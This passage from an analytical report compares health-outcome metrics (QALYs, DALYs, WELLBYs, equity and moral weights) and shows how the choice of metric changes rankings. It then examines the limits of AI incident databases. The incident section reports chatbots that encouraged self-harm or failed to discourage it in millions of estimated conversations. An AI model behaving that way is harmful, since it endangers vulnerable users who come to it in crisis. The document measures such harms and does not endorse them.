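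Airoldi and Morton (2009), in *Adjusting life for quality or disability*, conclude that this is why DALYs rank interventions in a systematically different way. They recommend measuring every death against one fixed age, which would remove the difference. Airoldi notes that a fixed age might be less suitable for the DALY's original purpose of measuring a population's total burden of disease. A planner who thinks health services should favour the young, as some people do, can use an explicit age weight and defend it.

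The pneumococcal results show that other details can outweigh the life table. In the UK, DALYs avoided exceeded QALYs gained, the opposite of what Airoldi's formula predicts. Augustovski and colleagues suggest this may be because their pneumococcal model gave even healthy people a QALY weight below 1, which reduced the QALYs gained.

### Lives or life-years

Counting life-years instead of lives made little difference to at least one large ranking of policies, though the choice is much debated on moral grounds. Graham and Vaupel (1981), in *Value of a Life*, collected the costs and benefits of 57 American policy options, from air bags to limits on benzene, and calculated the cost per life saved and per life-year saved. Thirteen options had no net cost. For the other 44, the rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order.

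A correlation that high still allows some reversals. In Graham and Vaupel's table, 46 of the 946 possible pairs, or about 5%, are in opposite orders on the two metrics. For example, banning saccharin, an artificial sweetener then suspected of causing cancer, cost less per life saved than one estimate for air bags ($136,000 compared with $300,000) but more per life-year ($8,500 compared with $7,300).

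Reversals were rare because the average years lost per death varied much less than the cost per life saved. Victims of car accidents lost an average of 41 years of life expectancy and victims of cancer 16, a ratio of about 2.6, while the cost per life saved ranged from $3,600 to $169 million. The cheapest programmes also tended to prevent accidents, which kill younger people, so switching to life-years usually increased their lead. The 41 years may be too high, since people who die in accidents may be frailer or more accident-prone than average. Graham and Vaupel cite another estimate of 25 years, which would make the two metrics even more similar.

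*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995) found an even wider range of costs. According to its abstract, some of the 587 interventions it covered saved money, while others cost more than $10 billion per life-year. Two of the researchers, Tammy Tengs and John Graham, then estimated that the United States could save 60,200 more lives a year at no extra cost by moving money to the most cost-effective options. Tengs's later report for the NCPA, an American think tank, says that the 185 interventions with national data saved 592,000 life-years annually, and that the best use of the same $21.4 billion would save 1,230,000. These totals show that the choice of programmes mattered a great deal under a single metric, but not whether maximising lives and maximising life-years would select the same interventions.

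Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, disputes the estimate. The government never implemented 79 of the 90 environmental measures in the study, and she calculates that Tengs and Graham treated at least 59 of these as if someone were paying for them, so there was no spending on those measures to move elsewhere. She also argues that their metric was biased against controls on toxic chemicals, because it counted life-years instead of lives, discounted them at 5% a year, and left out non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems.

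Her objection to discounting matters more than the choice between lives and life-years. Suppose a chemical causes fatal cancer 30 years after exposure. Using Graham and Vaupel's figures of 41 and 16 years, discounting at 5% from the date of exposure would make a fatal car accident count about seven times as much as a death from cancer, instead of 2.6 times. When costs vary by a factor of thousands, a factor of seven would still not change the order of most pairs of programmes, but it could decide between programmes with similar costs.

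### Deaths or years of healthy life

Deaths and life-years both leave out illness that doesn't kill. DALYs include it, which can change a ranking much more than switching from deaths to life-years does. The Global Burden of Disease study's estimates for 2021 attribute many DALYs to low back pain and depression but no deaths to either (suicides are counted separately). Ischaemic heart disease caused the most deaths worldwide that year, but COVID-19 caused the most DALYs. Disorders of newborns caused more DALYs than strokes did, although strokes killed several times as many people, because a newborn who dies loses almost an entire life.

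Researchers don't closely follow disease burden when they choose which treatments to study. Neumann and colleagues compared the number of cost-effectiveness studies on each disease with the DALYs it causes. HIV, tuberculosis and cancers had more studies than their burden would predict, while injuries and disorders of newborns had fewer. This may be partly because some diseases have more promising treatments, or more treatments that companies want to sell. Either way, a funder who ranks only interventions with published estimates will miss some of the largest sources of lost health.

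### Who should get the first vaccines?

When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce in early 2021, governments had to choose who would get them first, and researchers compared the options on several metrics. In *Model-informed COVID-19 vaccine prioritization strategies by age and serostatus*, Bubar, Reinholt and colleagues (2021) simulated a year of the epidemic under five strategies, which gave the first doses to people under 20, adults aged 20 to 49, all adults, adults over 60, or everyone equally. In their main scenarios, the vaccine was 90% effective and blocked transmission, and 0.2% of the population received it each day.

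The results depended on the metric and the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. The table shows which age group should come first in the American simulations.

| Goal | Faster spread (reproduction number 1.5) | Slower spread (1.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest infections | 20–49 | 20–49 |
| Fewest deaths | Over 60 | 20–49 |
| Fewest life-years lost | Over 60 | 20–49 |

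Younger adults meet more people, so vaccinating them prevents the most infections. Older adults are much more likely to die if infected. When the virus spreads fast, older adults need to be vaccinated themselves, and the best strategy depends on the metric. When it spreads slowly, vaccinating the people who transmit it can protect everyone else, and one strategy does best on all three metrics. Its advantage is small if there is enough vaccine for more than a quarter of the population. People who disagreed about the metric in 2021 could therefore have agreed on the policy if they had known that transmission was low.

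Most other models also found a conflict between preventing infections and preventing deaths. Saadi, Chi and colleagues (2021), in *Models of COVID-19 vaccine prioritisation*, reviewed 43 studies. Those that minimised deaths mostly put older people first, and those that minimised cases mostly favoured younger adults or people with many contacts. Exceptions included ten studies in which vaccinating the people most likely to catch the virus also prevented the most deaths. *Age-Stratified Model to Assess Health Outcomes of COVID-19 Vaccination Strategies, Ghana* shows how much the choice of metric could change the number of deaths. In its main scenario, vaccinating a million people within three months prevented more than 7,000 deaths if people aged 65 and over came first. Starting with people under 25 led to the fewest infections but prevented only 2,317 deaths.

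*Vaccinating the Oldest Against Covid-19 Saves Both the Most Lives* (Goldstein, Cassidy and Wachter, 2021) showed that in the United States, Germany and South Korea, the oldest should come first whether the goal is to save lives or life-years. Many people had expected these metrics to conflict too, since older people have fewer years left to lose, but the risk of dying from COVID-19 rose with age faster than remaining life expectancy fell. As an invented example, suppose the virus would kill 8% of 85-year-olds, who have six years left, and 0.4% of 55-year-olds, who have 28. Protecting 100 people of each age would save 48 life-years in the older group and about 11 in the younger.

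Vaccinating the oldest people first doesn't save the most life-years in every country. *Optimal vaccination age varies across countries* (Pifarré i Arolas, Acosta and Myrskylä, 2021) repeated the calculation for 40 countries and found 12 where vaccinating a younger group first would save more life-years. In Peru, where COVID-19 killed relatively more people in middle age, vaccinating 70-year-olds would have saved the most life-years. The metrics can also conflict when a planner divides doses between countries. Saadi and colleagues describe a global model in which sharing doses in proportion to population, then vaccinating older people first within each country, prevented the most deaths. When the goal was to save life-years, lower-middle-income countries received the most doses.

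Two narrower comparisons support Goldstein and colleagues. *Fairness and efficiency considerations in COVID-19 vaccine allocation strategies* estimated that vaccinating 1,000 Americans aged 65 to 74 saved 6.5 years of life, compared with 2.1 for 1,000 front-line workers. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* simulated rules for allocating scarce ventilators and found that the rules that saved more lives also saved more life-years on average.

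### Best value or largest total

Switching from benefit per dose or per dollar to total benefit can also change a ranking. *Risk factor targeting for vaccine prioritization during the COVID-19 pandemic* simulated six months of vaccination by age. The table gives the total benefits for five of the seven age groups, then the benefits per 100,000 people vaccinated.

| Age | Cases averted | Deaths averted | DALYs averted | Cases per 100,000 | Deaths per 100,000 | DALYs per 100,000 |
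|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and over | 8,300 | 3,100 | 20,000 | 640 | 240 | 1,550 |
| 70–79 | 19,000 | 2,100 | 29,000 | 860 | 95 | 1,320 |
| 60–69 | 49,000 | 1,900 | 39,000 | 1,330 | 52 | 1,060 |
| 50–59 | 65,000 | 1,100 | 32,000 | 1,410 | 24 | 690 |
| 30–39 | 67,000 | 210 | 9,900 | 1,320 | 4 | 200 |

The total benefit of vaccination is greatest for people in their thirties when measured in cases, people over 80 when measured in deaths, and people in their sixties when measured in DALYs. People in their sixties come first on DALYs only because there are nearly three times as many of them as people over 80. Per person vaccinated, people over 80 come first on both deaths and DALYs, and these two metrics put all seven age groups in the same order. A government with a limited number of doses should use the figures per person. Even on those figures, cases and deaths put 13 of the 21 pairs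 of age groups in opposite orders.

Ranking measures by cost-effectiveness can produce a very different list from ranking them by total health benefit. *Ranking Preventive Interventions from Different Policy Domains* (van der Vliet, Suijkerbuijk and colleagues, 2020) compares 51 measures that the Netherlands had not yet introduced, from food taxes to roundabouts. Thirteen would save more money than they cost. The researchers listed the best 20 of the other 38 by cost per DALY averted, and the best 20 of all 51 by total DALYs averted. Only five measures are on both lists, partly because ten of those on the second list save money and were therefore excluded from the first.

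The second most cost-effective measure was a national non-smoking day, at €160 per DALY, but it would avert only 28 DALYs. A combined pill for people at risk of heart disease cost €9,523 per DALY and missed the top 20 for cost-effectiveness, yet it would avert 296,000. By these figures, the non-smoking day would cost less than €5,000 in total and the pill about €2.8 billion. A health ministry could fund the first and still have almost its whole budget left, so it needs to know how much money each option could use as well as how cost-effective it is.

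The totals also depend on assumptions about participation. Van der Vliet and colleagues assumed that taxes and regulations would reach everyone but that only 1% of eligible people would join most individual programmes. At 1% participation, text messages that help smokers quit would avert about 12,000 DALYs. If every eligible smoker took part, the messages would avert nearly 1.2 million, more than twice as many as a tax on junk food, which came first in the published list.

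When the budget is fixed and programmes can be expanded or cut, value per dollar is the better guide. Tengs's report for the NCPA compares spending rules for ten interventions with a combined budget of $210 million. Starting with the interventions that save the most life-years in total saved 8,357 life-years a year, while starting with those that save the most per dollar saved 9,325. Starting with the interventions that affect the most people saved 8,999, even though the first one funded was seat belts on school buses, which cost $2.8 million per life-year.

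### Why some substitutions are safer than others

The vaccine figures fit the reversal formula, in which the order changes more often when the conversion factor varies more than the original scores. Between the youngest and oldest adults, deaths averted per case averted vary about 300-fold, while cases averted per person vaccinated vary only about twofold, so the conversion from cases to deaths largely determines the ranking by deaths. DALYs averted per death averted vary about ninefold, but deaths averted per person vaccinated vary about 170-fold, so converting deaths to DALYs leaves the order unchanged.

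Switching between lives and life-years, or between QALYs and DALYs, is therefore usually harmless when the options differ greatly in cost-effectiveness. It is riskier when the options are close, or when they mostly help old or very ill patients, because the life tables used in DALYs put these patients at a disadvantage. Counting infections instead of deaths is unsafe, and so is counting only deaths when some options prevent illnesses that disable people without killing them.

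AI incident counts are probably more like infection counts than QALYs, since a single database entry can describe either an offensive image or a fatal crash.

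## Do equity and wellbeing weights change what gets funded?

QALYs and DALYs usually support the same decisions, partly because both count only health and normally give a year of it the same value whoever gains it. Governments and charities also use metrics that give extra weight to some patients, or that replace health with wellbeing or money. Some of these metrics have changed which treatments patients receive.

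### Extra weight for people in worse health

Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis measures who gains health as well as how much. *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Asaria, Griffin and Cookson, 2015) explains the method's two stages using the British bowel cancer screening programme as an example. Analysts first estimate how healthy each social group would be under each option, after subtracting the health that other patients lose because the money isn't spent on them. Then they compare the options on both total health and inequality.

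Most studies make that comparison with the Atkinson index, which contains a parameter, ε, for aversion to inequality. If a population has *n* equal groups with healthy life expectancies h₁ to hₙ, the analyst calculates:

EDE = [(h₁^(1−ε) + … + hₙ^(1−ε)) / n]^(1/(1−ε))

The equally distributed equivalent (EDE) is the healthy life expectancy that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. It equals the average when ε is 0 and falls towards the level of the worst-off group as ε rises.

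Suppose the poorer half of a country can expect 62 healthy years and the richer half 74 (invented figures), an average of 68. *Efficiency and equity of community-based falls prevention pathways* reports an inequality aversion (ε) of 11 from research with the English public. At that value the equally distributed equivalent (EDE) is 65.4 years, so people would give up 2.6 years of average health to remove the gap. A small gain counts about seven times as much for the poorer half, since (74/62)^11 is 7.0. A programme that gives the poorer half 100 healthy years would therefore rank above one that gives the richer half 300. The two would rank equally if ε were about 6.2.

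Total health and equality seldom seem to conflict. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological heterogeneity and equity challenges of distributional cost-effectiveness analysis in healthcare*, reviewed 28 studies. In 24 of them, at least one programme was good for both. Six found a conflict, either a cost-effective programme that widened inequality or one that narrowed it but cost too much. Some studies tested several programmes and appear in both groups. One Australian study of COVID-19 found an option that saved money and improved health but increased inequality.

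An equity weight can change a yes-or-no decision only where there is such a conflict, so it could have changed the decision in at most six of the 28 studies (21%). The review counts conflicts rather than changed recommendations, and the true share is probably lower because the weight must also be large enough to reverse the decision. Equity weights can change rankings more easily, because two programmes that both improve health and equality can swap places if one produces more health and the other does more for the poor.

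The published studies may also over-represent programmes that improve equity. Cookson, Griffin and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Comes of Age*, discuss an earlier review of 54 studies, of which 78% found that a programme improved equity and only 6% that it worsened equity. They warn that this may reflect publication bias. Results also depend on who loses when a health service pays for something new. If the health service cuts services that poorer patients use most, a programme that seems to reduce inequality could increase it. Only five of the 28 studies tested different assumptions about who loses.

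### Severe illness and quality of life

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which new treatments England's health service should buy. In April, NICE (2026) raised its usual limit to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY gained. It also multiplies the QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 if the patients are severely ill, which in effect raises the £35,000 limit to £42,000 or £59,500.

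NICE measures severity by the future QALYs that patients lose to their illness, as a number and as a share of what they would otherwise expect. It applies the lower of two severity weights to a loss of at least 12 QALYs and the higher one to a loss of at least 18. A 30-year-old who expects 40 QALYs and loses half of them gets the higher weight. An 80-year-old who expects 6 QALYs and loses 5.5 can qualify only through the share lost, which is 92%. In a sample of 39 past decisions, the average weight was 1.13, so severity usually makes a modest difference.

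NICE accepts much higher costs per QALY for very rare diseases. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* (Charlton, 2021) describes a separate programme with a limit of £100,000 per QALY, rising to £300,000 for very large health gains, when the ordinary limit was £20,000 to £30,000. NICE had recommended all 13 drugs it had appraised this way. Most of the published costs per QALY were above £80,000, so these drugs would have failed the ordinary test. The health service could probably have gained a QALY elsewhere for £5,000 to £15,000, so each QALY bought at the higher limits meant that other patients lost between 6 and 60 QALYs.

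The quality-of-life weights used to calculate QALYs can matter as much as any weights applied to the QALYs afterwards. NICE prefers to take these quality-of-life weights from a patient questionnaire called the EQ-5D. On 27 August 2026, NICE replaced the old three-level scoring with a five-level version and new values from the British public (Lamb, 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*). The old values came from a 1993 survey. *EQ-5D population norms for England* finds that the new values give relatively more weight to anxiety, depression and usual activities. They also rate most poor states of health as less bad than the old values did.

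An invented example shows which drugs gain from this. Suppose the value of a year with an illness rises from 0.4 to 0.55, and the value of a year with it when well treated rises from 0.7 to 0.75. The benefit of a drug that adds two years of life with the illness then rises from 0.8 to 1.1 QALYs, while the benefit of a drug that raises two years to the well-treated level without extending life falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

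*Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) recalculated 39 past NICE decisions with the new values and found the same pattern.

| Type of drug | Decisions | Median change in QALYs gained | Median change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs | 17 | +14% | −12% |
| Other drugs that extend life | 11 | +10% | −9% |
| Other drugs that only improve quality of life | 11 | −37% | +59% |

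All 17 cancer drugs gained, and all 11 drugs in the last row lost. The drugs that lost include treatments for migraine, psoriasis, ulcerative colitis and sleep apnoea. By these medians, a migraine drug would now rank behind a cancer drug unless the cancer drug's cost per QALY had been at least 1.8 times as high under the old values (1.59/0.88).

A drug in the last row that used to cost £25,000 per QALY would now typically cost nearly £40,000, which is over the limit. NICE still expects little effect on access. Most of these drugs gain very few QALYs per patient, so a small price cut can greatly reduce the cost per QALY. Lamb, writing for the drug industry's trade association, says its check of 71 appraisals found that patients could lose access to some medicines. The association has an interest in the answer, but NICE's reassurance relies partly on confidential prices that outsiders can't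 check. NICE's *The EQ-5D-5L* explains that the new values apply only to appraisals that start after the change, so it will take time to see how they affect access.

### Bednets or therapy?

Some funders want to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that make people happier. The Happier Lives Institute does this by evaluating charities in WELLBYs. Its report *The elephant in the bednet* (Plant, McGuire and Dupret, 2022) compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides insecticide-treated bednets, with StrongMinds, which offers group therapy to women with depression in Africa. The report estimates that therapy produced 77 WELLBYs per $1,000, but its estimate for bednets depends on philosophical assumptions.

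To value a life in WELLBYs, an analyst needs a neutral point, the level of life satisfaction at which living is neither good nor bad for someone. If every lost year counts fully, then:

WELLBYs per death prevented = (life satisfaction − neutral point) × years gained

Plant and colleagues assumed an average life satisfaction of 4.95 out of 10, 50 extra years of life and a cost of $3,000 per death prevented. With a neutral point of 0, preventing a death is worth 4.95 × 50 = 247 WELLBYs, or about 83 per $1,000. Less grief and higher incomes add another six or seven.

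They also considered two other views of death. On the time-relative interest account, death is less bad for infants because they have little psychological connection to their future selves. This matters because 58% of people who die of malaria are under five. Epicureans hold that death isn't bad for the person who dies, since nobody is left to suffer the loss.

| View of death | Neutral point | WELLBYs per $1,000 from bednets |
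|---|---|---|
| Every lost year counts fully | 0 | 90 |
| Every lost year counts fully | 0.5 | 81 |
| Every lost year counts fully | 2 | 56 |
| Every lost year counts fully | 5 | about 6 |
| Full weight only from age 5 | 0 | 56 |
| Full weight only from age 25 | 0 | 41 |
| Death is not bad for the person who dies | any | about 6 |

(The figure for a neutral point of 2 follows from their formula.) Bednets beat therapy only if every lost year counts fully and the neutral point is below about 0.7. Even then, the lead is only 17% (90 against 77), although the summary of the work gives it as 30%.

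All three views are hard to accept. Counting every lost year fully requires a sharp line, such as birth, before which death doesn't matter. The time-relative account seems to imply that a pregnant woman does little wrong by taking a drug that will cause severe birth defects. Few philosophers accept the full Epicurean view. The neutral point is just as hard to set. Placing it at 0 means that nobody can have a bad life, while placing it at 5 means that the average person in Rwanda, where life satisfaction is about 3, would be better off not existing. Small surveys have produced estimates of 0.56 in Ghana and Kenya, about 2 in Britain, and 2.5 in a combined sample from the United States, Brazil and China.

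In March 2023, GiveWell, a larger charity evaluator that recommends bednets, published a reply that mainly disputed the facts. It accepted that therapy initially improves depression scores by 0.8 standard deviations. It then multiplied that effect by 0.8 because participants may tell researchers what they want to hear, by 0.85 for publication bias, and by 0.75 because programmes tend to work less well outside trials. After allowing for how long the benefit lasts and how much it helps the rest of the household, GiveWell estimated about 1.8 WELLBYs per person treated. At $105 per person, that is 17 WELLBYs per $1,000, compared with 70 for bednets. GiveWell called these adjustments subjective and gave a range of 3 to 57 WELLBYs per $1,000 for therapy.

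The largest disagreement was over how much the patient's family benefits. Plant and colleagues had assumed, based on three studies, that each other member of the household gets 53% of the patient's benefit, while GiveWell assumed 15%. A blogger pointed out that in one of the three studies the parents' depression had got worse. In its *Response to GiveWell's assessment of StrongMinds* (2023), the institute accepted that about half of GiveWell's total reduction was clearly supported or at least plausible. It also objected that GiveWell had chosen the philosophical assumptions most favourable to saving lives without telling readers that other reasonable ones reverse the ranking.

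The institute now mostly agrees with GiveWell on the facts. Its *Charity evaluations* page gives 1.8 WELLBYs per person treated, the same as GiveWell's 2023 estimate. Therapy still scores 40 WELLBYs per $1,000 because the cost has fallen to about $45 per person.

With these revisions, if every lost year counts fully and the bednet figures stay as they were in 2022, the neutral point at which the charities tie rises from 0.7 to 2.9 using the institute's current estimate for therapy, and to 4.3 using GiveWell's. The three survey results fell on both sides of 0.7 but are all below 2.9, so a donor who holds this view of death can now choose bednets without knowing exactly where the neutral point is. An Epicurean should still choose therapy on any of these estimates.

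The same problem would arise in AI safety. The hypothetical pathogen safeguards from earlier prevent 100 deaths, each of which would have cut a life short by 30 years. If the victims' life satisfaction would have averaged 7, the safeguards are worth 21,000 WELLBYs with a neutral point of 0, and 15,000 with a neutral point of 2. Limits on AI companions that gave 50,000 people 0.3 WELLBYs each would also be worth 15,000, so the safeguards would come first with a neutral point of 0 but tie with the limits at 2.

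### Whose lives are worth most in money?

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs, or from surveys of what they would pay for safety. Richer people can pay more, so using each person's own figure favours protecting the rich. American agencies avoid this by using a single average, while a value per life-year favours the young.

A social welfare function adds up people's wellbeing instead of their money, so it applies an equity weight to what each person would pay. The table compares these methods for two invented people in a country where the typical income is $60,000. The older person earns $120,000, has 15 years left, and would pay $200 to cut their risk of death by one in 100,000. The younger person earns $30,000, has 50 years left, and would pay $70 for the same reduction.

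| Value of preventing one expected death | Among people like the older person | Among people like the younger person |
|---|---|---|
| What each person would pay | $20 million | $7 million |
| One value for everyone | $14.2 million | $14.2 million |
| $500,000 per life-year | $7.5 million | $25 million |
| Social welfare function | $8.1 million | $17.2 million |

The last row uses the Green Book's equity weights, with its parameter of 1.3. Some social welfare functions also give priority to people whose whole lives have gone worse. This would favour the younger person further, because she would die having had fewer good years.

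Using people's own valuations can favour the rich, but it also avoids making people pay more for protection than they think it is worth. If the younger group has to pay for its own protection, a regulator who values each life at $14.2 million could charge them $142 each for a reduction in risk that they value at $70, when they might prefer to spend the money on rent. This argument is much weaker when somebody else pays, as donors to AI safety or malaria charities do.

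GiveWell measures benefits in units rather than dollars, with one unit equal to the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. Doubling consumption costs much less for a poor person than for a rich one, so this unit favours the poor in the same way as a social welfare function. GiveWell (2025) assigns 84 units to preventing the death of a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old, 86 for a 40-year-old and 12 for someone over 80. A year of healthy life lost to disability counts as 2.3 units.

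In early 2019, GiveWell based its weights on its staff's values and counted a child's death as 48 units and an adult's as 85. A survey of about 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya then showed that they valued saving lives, especially children's, much more highly than the staff did. GiveWell raised both figures to 100, and later adjusted them by age after surveying about 70 of its largest donors. GiveWell says in *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* that its weights are part of the reason it funds more health programmes than programmes that raise incomes. If it doubled the weight on consumption, some income programmes that now fall short would qualify for funding.

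### The list that Oregon rejected

Around 1990, Oregon wanted to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, from those below 58% of the federal poverty line to everyone below the line. To afford this, the state planned to rank medical services by cost-effectiveness and pay only for those above a certain rank. *Priority setting in health care* describes 11 public hearings, 47 town meetings and a telephone survey that helped the state set the quality-of-life weights.

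The public hated the result, which ranked some cheap and efficient treatments, such as capping teeth, above treatments that could save a life, such as removing an appendix. Oregon abandoned the method. Its commissioners instead ranked broad categories of care by judgement and public input, and used cost only to break ties within a category. Federal officials then objected that the plan discriminated against disabled people, and required further changes.

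Charlton links the outcry to the "rule of rescue", a term the ethicist Albert Jonsen coined in 1986 for the urge to save people in immediate danger whatever the cost. If that urge is only a psychological reflex, Oregon gave up health gains for no good reason. But people may have noticed that the metric left out something they value, such as security for those facing death. We can't tell from their reaction alone which explanation is right.

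GiveWell used a similar test on the therapy estimate. It calculated that the original figures implied treating about 20 people for depression was better than preventing a child's death, which it found hard to believe. By GiveWell's own figures, it would take 137 people. Checking a metric against particular cases can expose mistakes, but if a funder adjusts the weights whenever a ranking looks wrong, the metric will only reflect what the funder already believed.

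### Are the weights too unreliable to use?

Critics can reasonably say that nobody knows these weights well enough to base decisions on them. GiveWell says it is not satisfied with its weights and that they lack a clear rationale. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes new surveys that GiveWell paid for in 2025. About a quarter of the people surveyed in Kenya said that no number of cash transfers would be better than saving one more child. Several techniques for getting more realistic answers didn't make the answers more consistent.

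The Kenyan results were broadly similar to those from 2019, so the answers aren't random. But they are hard to combine. If one person refuses every trade, their implied weight on a child's life is infinite, and so is the average. An analyst can use the median, cap the extreme answers or leave them out, but each option favours income programmes more than people who refused every trade would accept.

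A plain sum of QALYs contains weights too, so refusing to choose weights doesn't solve the problem. Switching values, the weights at which a decision changes, can at least show which decisions depend on uncertain weights. GiveWell very roughly estimates that $10,000 could double the consumption of 15 people for a year, correct clubfoot for eight children, or prevent two children from dying of malaria. With weights of 1, 30 and 127 respectively, these outcomes are worth 15, 240 and 254 units.

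The cash transfers would need about 17 times their current weight to come first, though this estimate leaves out any benefits to health or neighbours. Errors in the weights are unlikely to be that large. Clubfoot treatment and malaria prevention are much closer, and they tie if a child's death counts as 120 units. Clubfoot treatment would come first at 100 units, the weight GiveWell used after its first survey, if its own weight stayed the same. A donor can be fairly confident that both health programmes do more good than the cash transfers, but can't be confident which of the two is better.

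## What do incident counts and legal damage thresholds leave out?

AI policy rarely uses explicit weights like GiveWell's. The numbers it uses most often are incident counts and legal thresholds that apply once an event could cause enough deaths or damage. These still weight harms implicitly, because a count gives every recorded event a weight of one and a threshold gives no weight to anything below it.

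### How two databases find incidents

Contributors send reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether each one describes an actual or near harm involving an AI system. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors come across cases while reading the news.

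The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to label each group of related articles from a news-tracking service as an incident, a hazard that could plausibly lead to one, or neither. If two articles about the same event appear more than four days apart, the monitor may count the event twice. It also picks up general articles about trends. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two sources, the database had 1,460 incidents and the monitor had 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards. By mid-September 2026, the OECD listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards.

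A harm reaches either source only if someone notices it, recognises that AI was involved, records it and reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. A fatal robotaxi crash in the United States easily meets all these conditions. Mengesha and colleagues contrast it with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Its victims may never learn why they were refused a loan.

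### Why counts rise

In TIME, Booth (2026) wrote that reports of AI incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. That doesn't show that AI became more dangerous to use, because a count is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose people use a product three times as much, each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, and journalists become twice as likely to report a harm. The number of reported incidents triples (3 × 0.5 × 2), while the true number of harms rises by 50% (3 × 0.5).

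Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for American chatbot users who seek support about suicide or self-harm. They searched both sources for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They then estimated the true numbers from user statistics and figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
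| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | about 10 times |
| The same, without duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful share of these conversations | 60% | 33% | about 0.55 times |

The estimates are rough because they assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT and that 0.15% of users have such conversations each week in both years. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty, they found only a 59% probability that use was rising while harm per conversation fell. Still, the recorded incidents are clearly a poor measure of the scale of the problem. Even the 12 database entries for 2025 could represent about 10,000 to 110,000 harms, because two of them describe patterns across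 many users.

The harmful share, which fell, is the right figure for judging whether chatbots are becoming safer, but a funder deciding how much harm is left to prevent needs the total, which rose. Harm that comes from growth in use still matters to that funder, so only the share of harms recorded distorts the count.

That distortion can reverse the ranking of two harms. Suppose a database has 20 records of one harm and five of another. If it includes half of all cases of the first but only one in 10,000 of the second, the true numbers are 40 and 50,000.

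### A test against California's crash reports

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies methods that public health agencies have long used to track disease with incomplete data to AI incidents. It proposes six phases for each type of incident, from no known cases, through rapid expansion, to a rare problem that safety measures keep under control. The method corrects incident counts for reporting delays, adjusts them for AI use and press attention where data exist, and assigns each month to a phase based on their level and trend.

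Self-driving cars offer an unusual chance to check the results. Companies that test them in California must report every collision within ten days, as well as the miles they drive each year. Abraham and colleagues assigned phases to the AI Incident Database's records and to the state's collision reports separately, then compared them over 85 months. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore:

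(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The test is somewhat harsh because the database had no incidents in 46 of the months, while California had at least one collision every month, so those 46 could never match. In the other 39 months, the phases agreed 13 times, so a regulator relying on the database would still usually have been wrong.

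Incident counts also don't account for miles driven. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat while companies drove more miles. Incidents per million miles appeared to fall, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

Abraham and colleagues recommend that panels of experts interpret incident data, and they tried this by reading the reports themselves. They excluded Tesla crashes because a human was supposed to be supervising the car. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so changes in risk would come mainly from miles driven. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023.

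They conclude that this reading recovered two important shifts in the state's data, probably the ones found statistically in December 2021 and August 2023. This is weak evidence for expert panels because the same researchers had also analysed the state's data. They acknowledge that their reading detects changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

Deepfakes have no measure of exposure equivalent to miles driven for cars, so Abraham and colleagues instead used the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They found a lasting increase in risk from March 2022, about a year before the raw incident count surged. But Mengesha and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, decided they could not classify the trend in deepfake scams, because attackers don't announce themselves and most failed attempts go unreported. This gap is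 serious because scams are the largest category in recent counts.

### Which mitigations do the counts favour?

The AI Incident Database added 257 incidents between February and July 2026. The table combines two batches that the editor Atherton (2026) grouped by theme in *AI Incident Roundup*, using slightly different categories each time. The last column gives an example mitigation that each category would support.

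| Theme | February–April | May–July | Example of a mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 22 | 27 | Identity checks on advertisers |
| Political misinformation and influence | 16 | 25 | Labels on AI-generated media |
| Errors in legal filings, journalism and official documents | 10 | 19 | Automatic citation checks |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 7 | 18 | Stricter road tests |
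| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 | Consent rules for copying voices and faces |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 | Limits on what agents can access |
| Sexual images and harassment | 11 | 12 | Filters in image generators |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or delusions | 9 | 11 | Safeguards for users in crisis |
| Policing and public services | 7 | 8 | Human review of automated decisions |
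| Pricing, employment, gambling and profiling | 3 | 5 | Audits of scoring systems |

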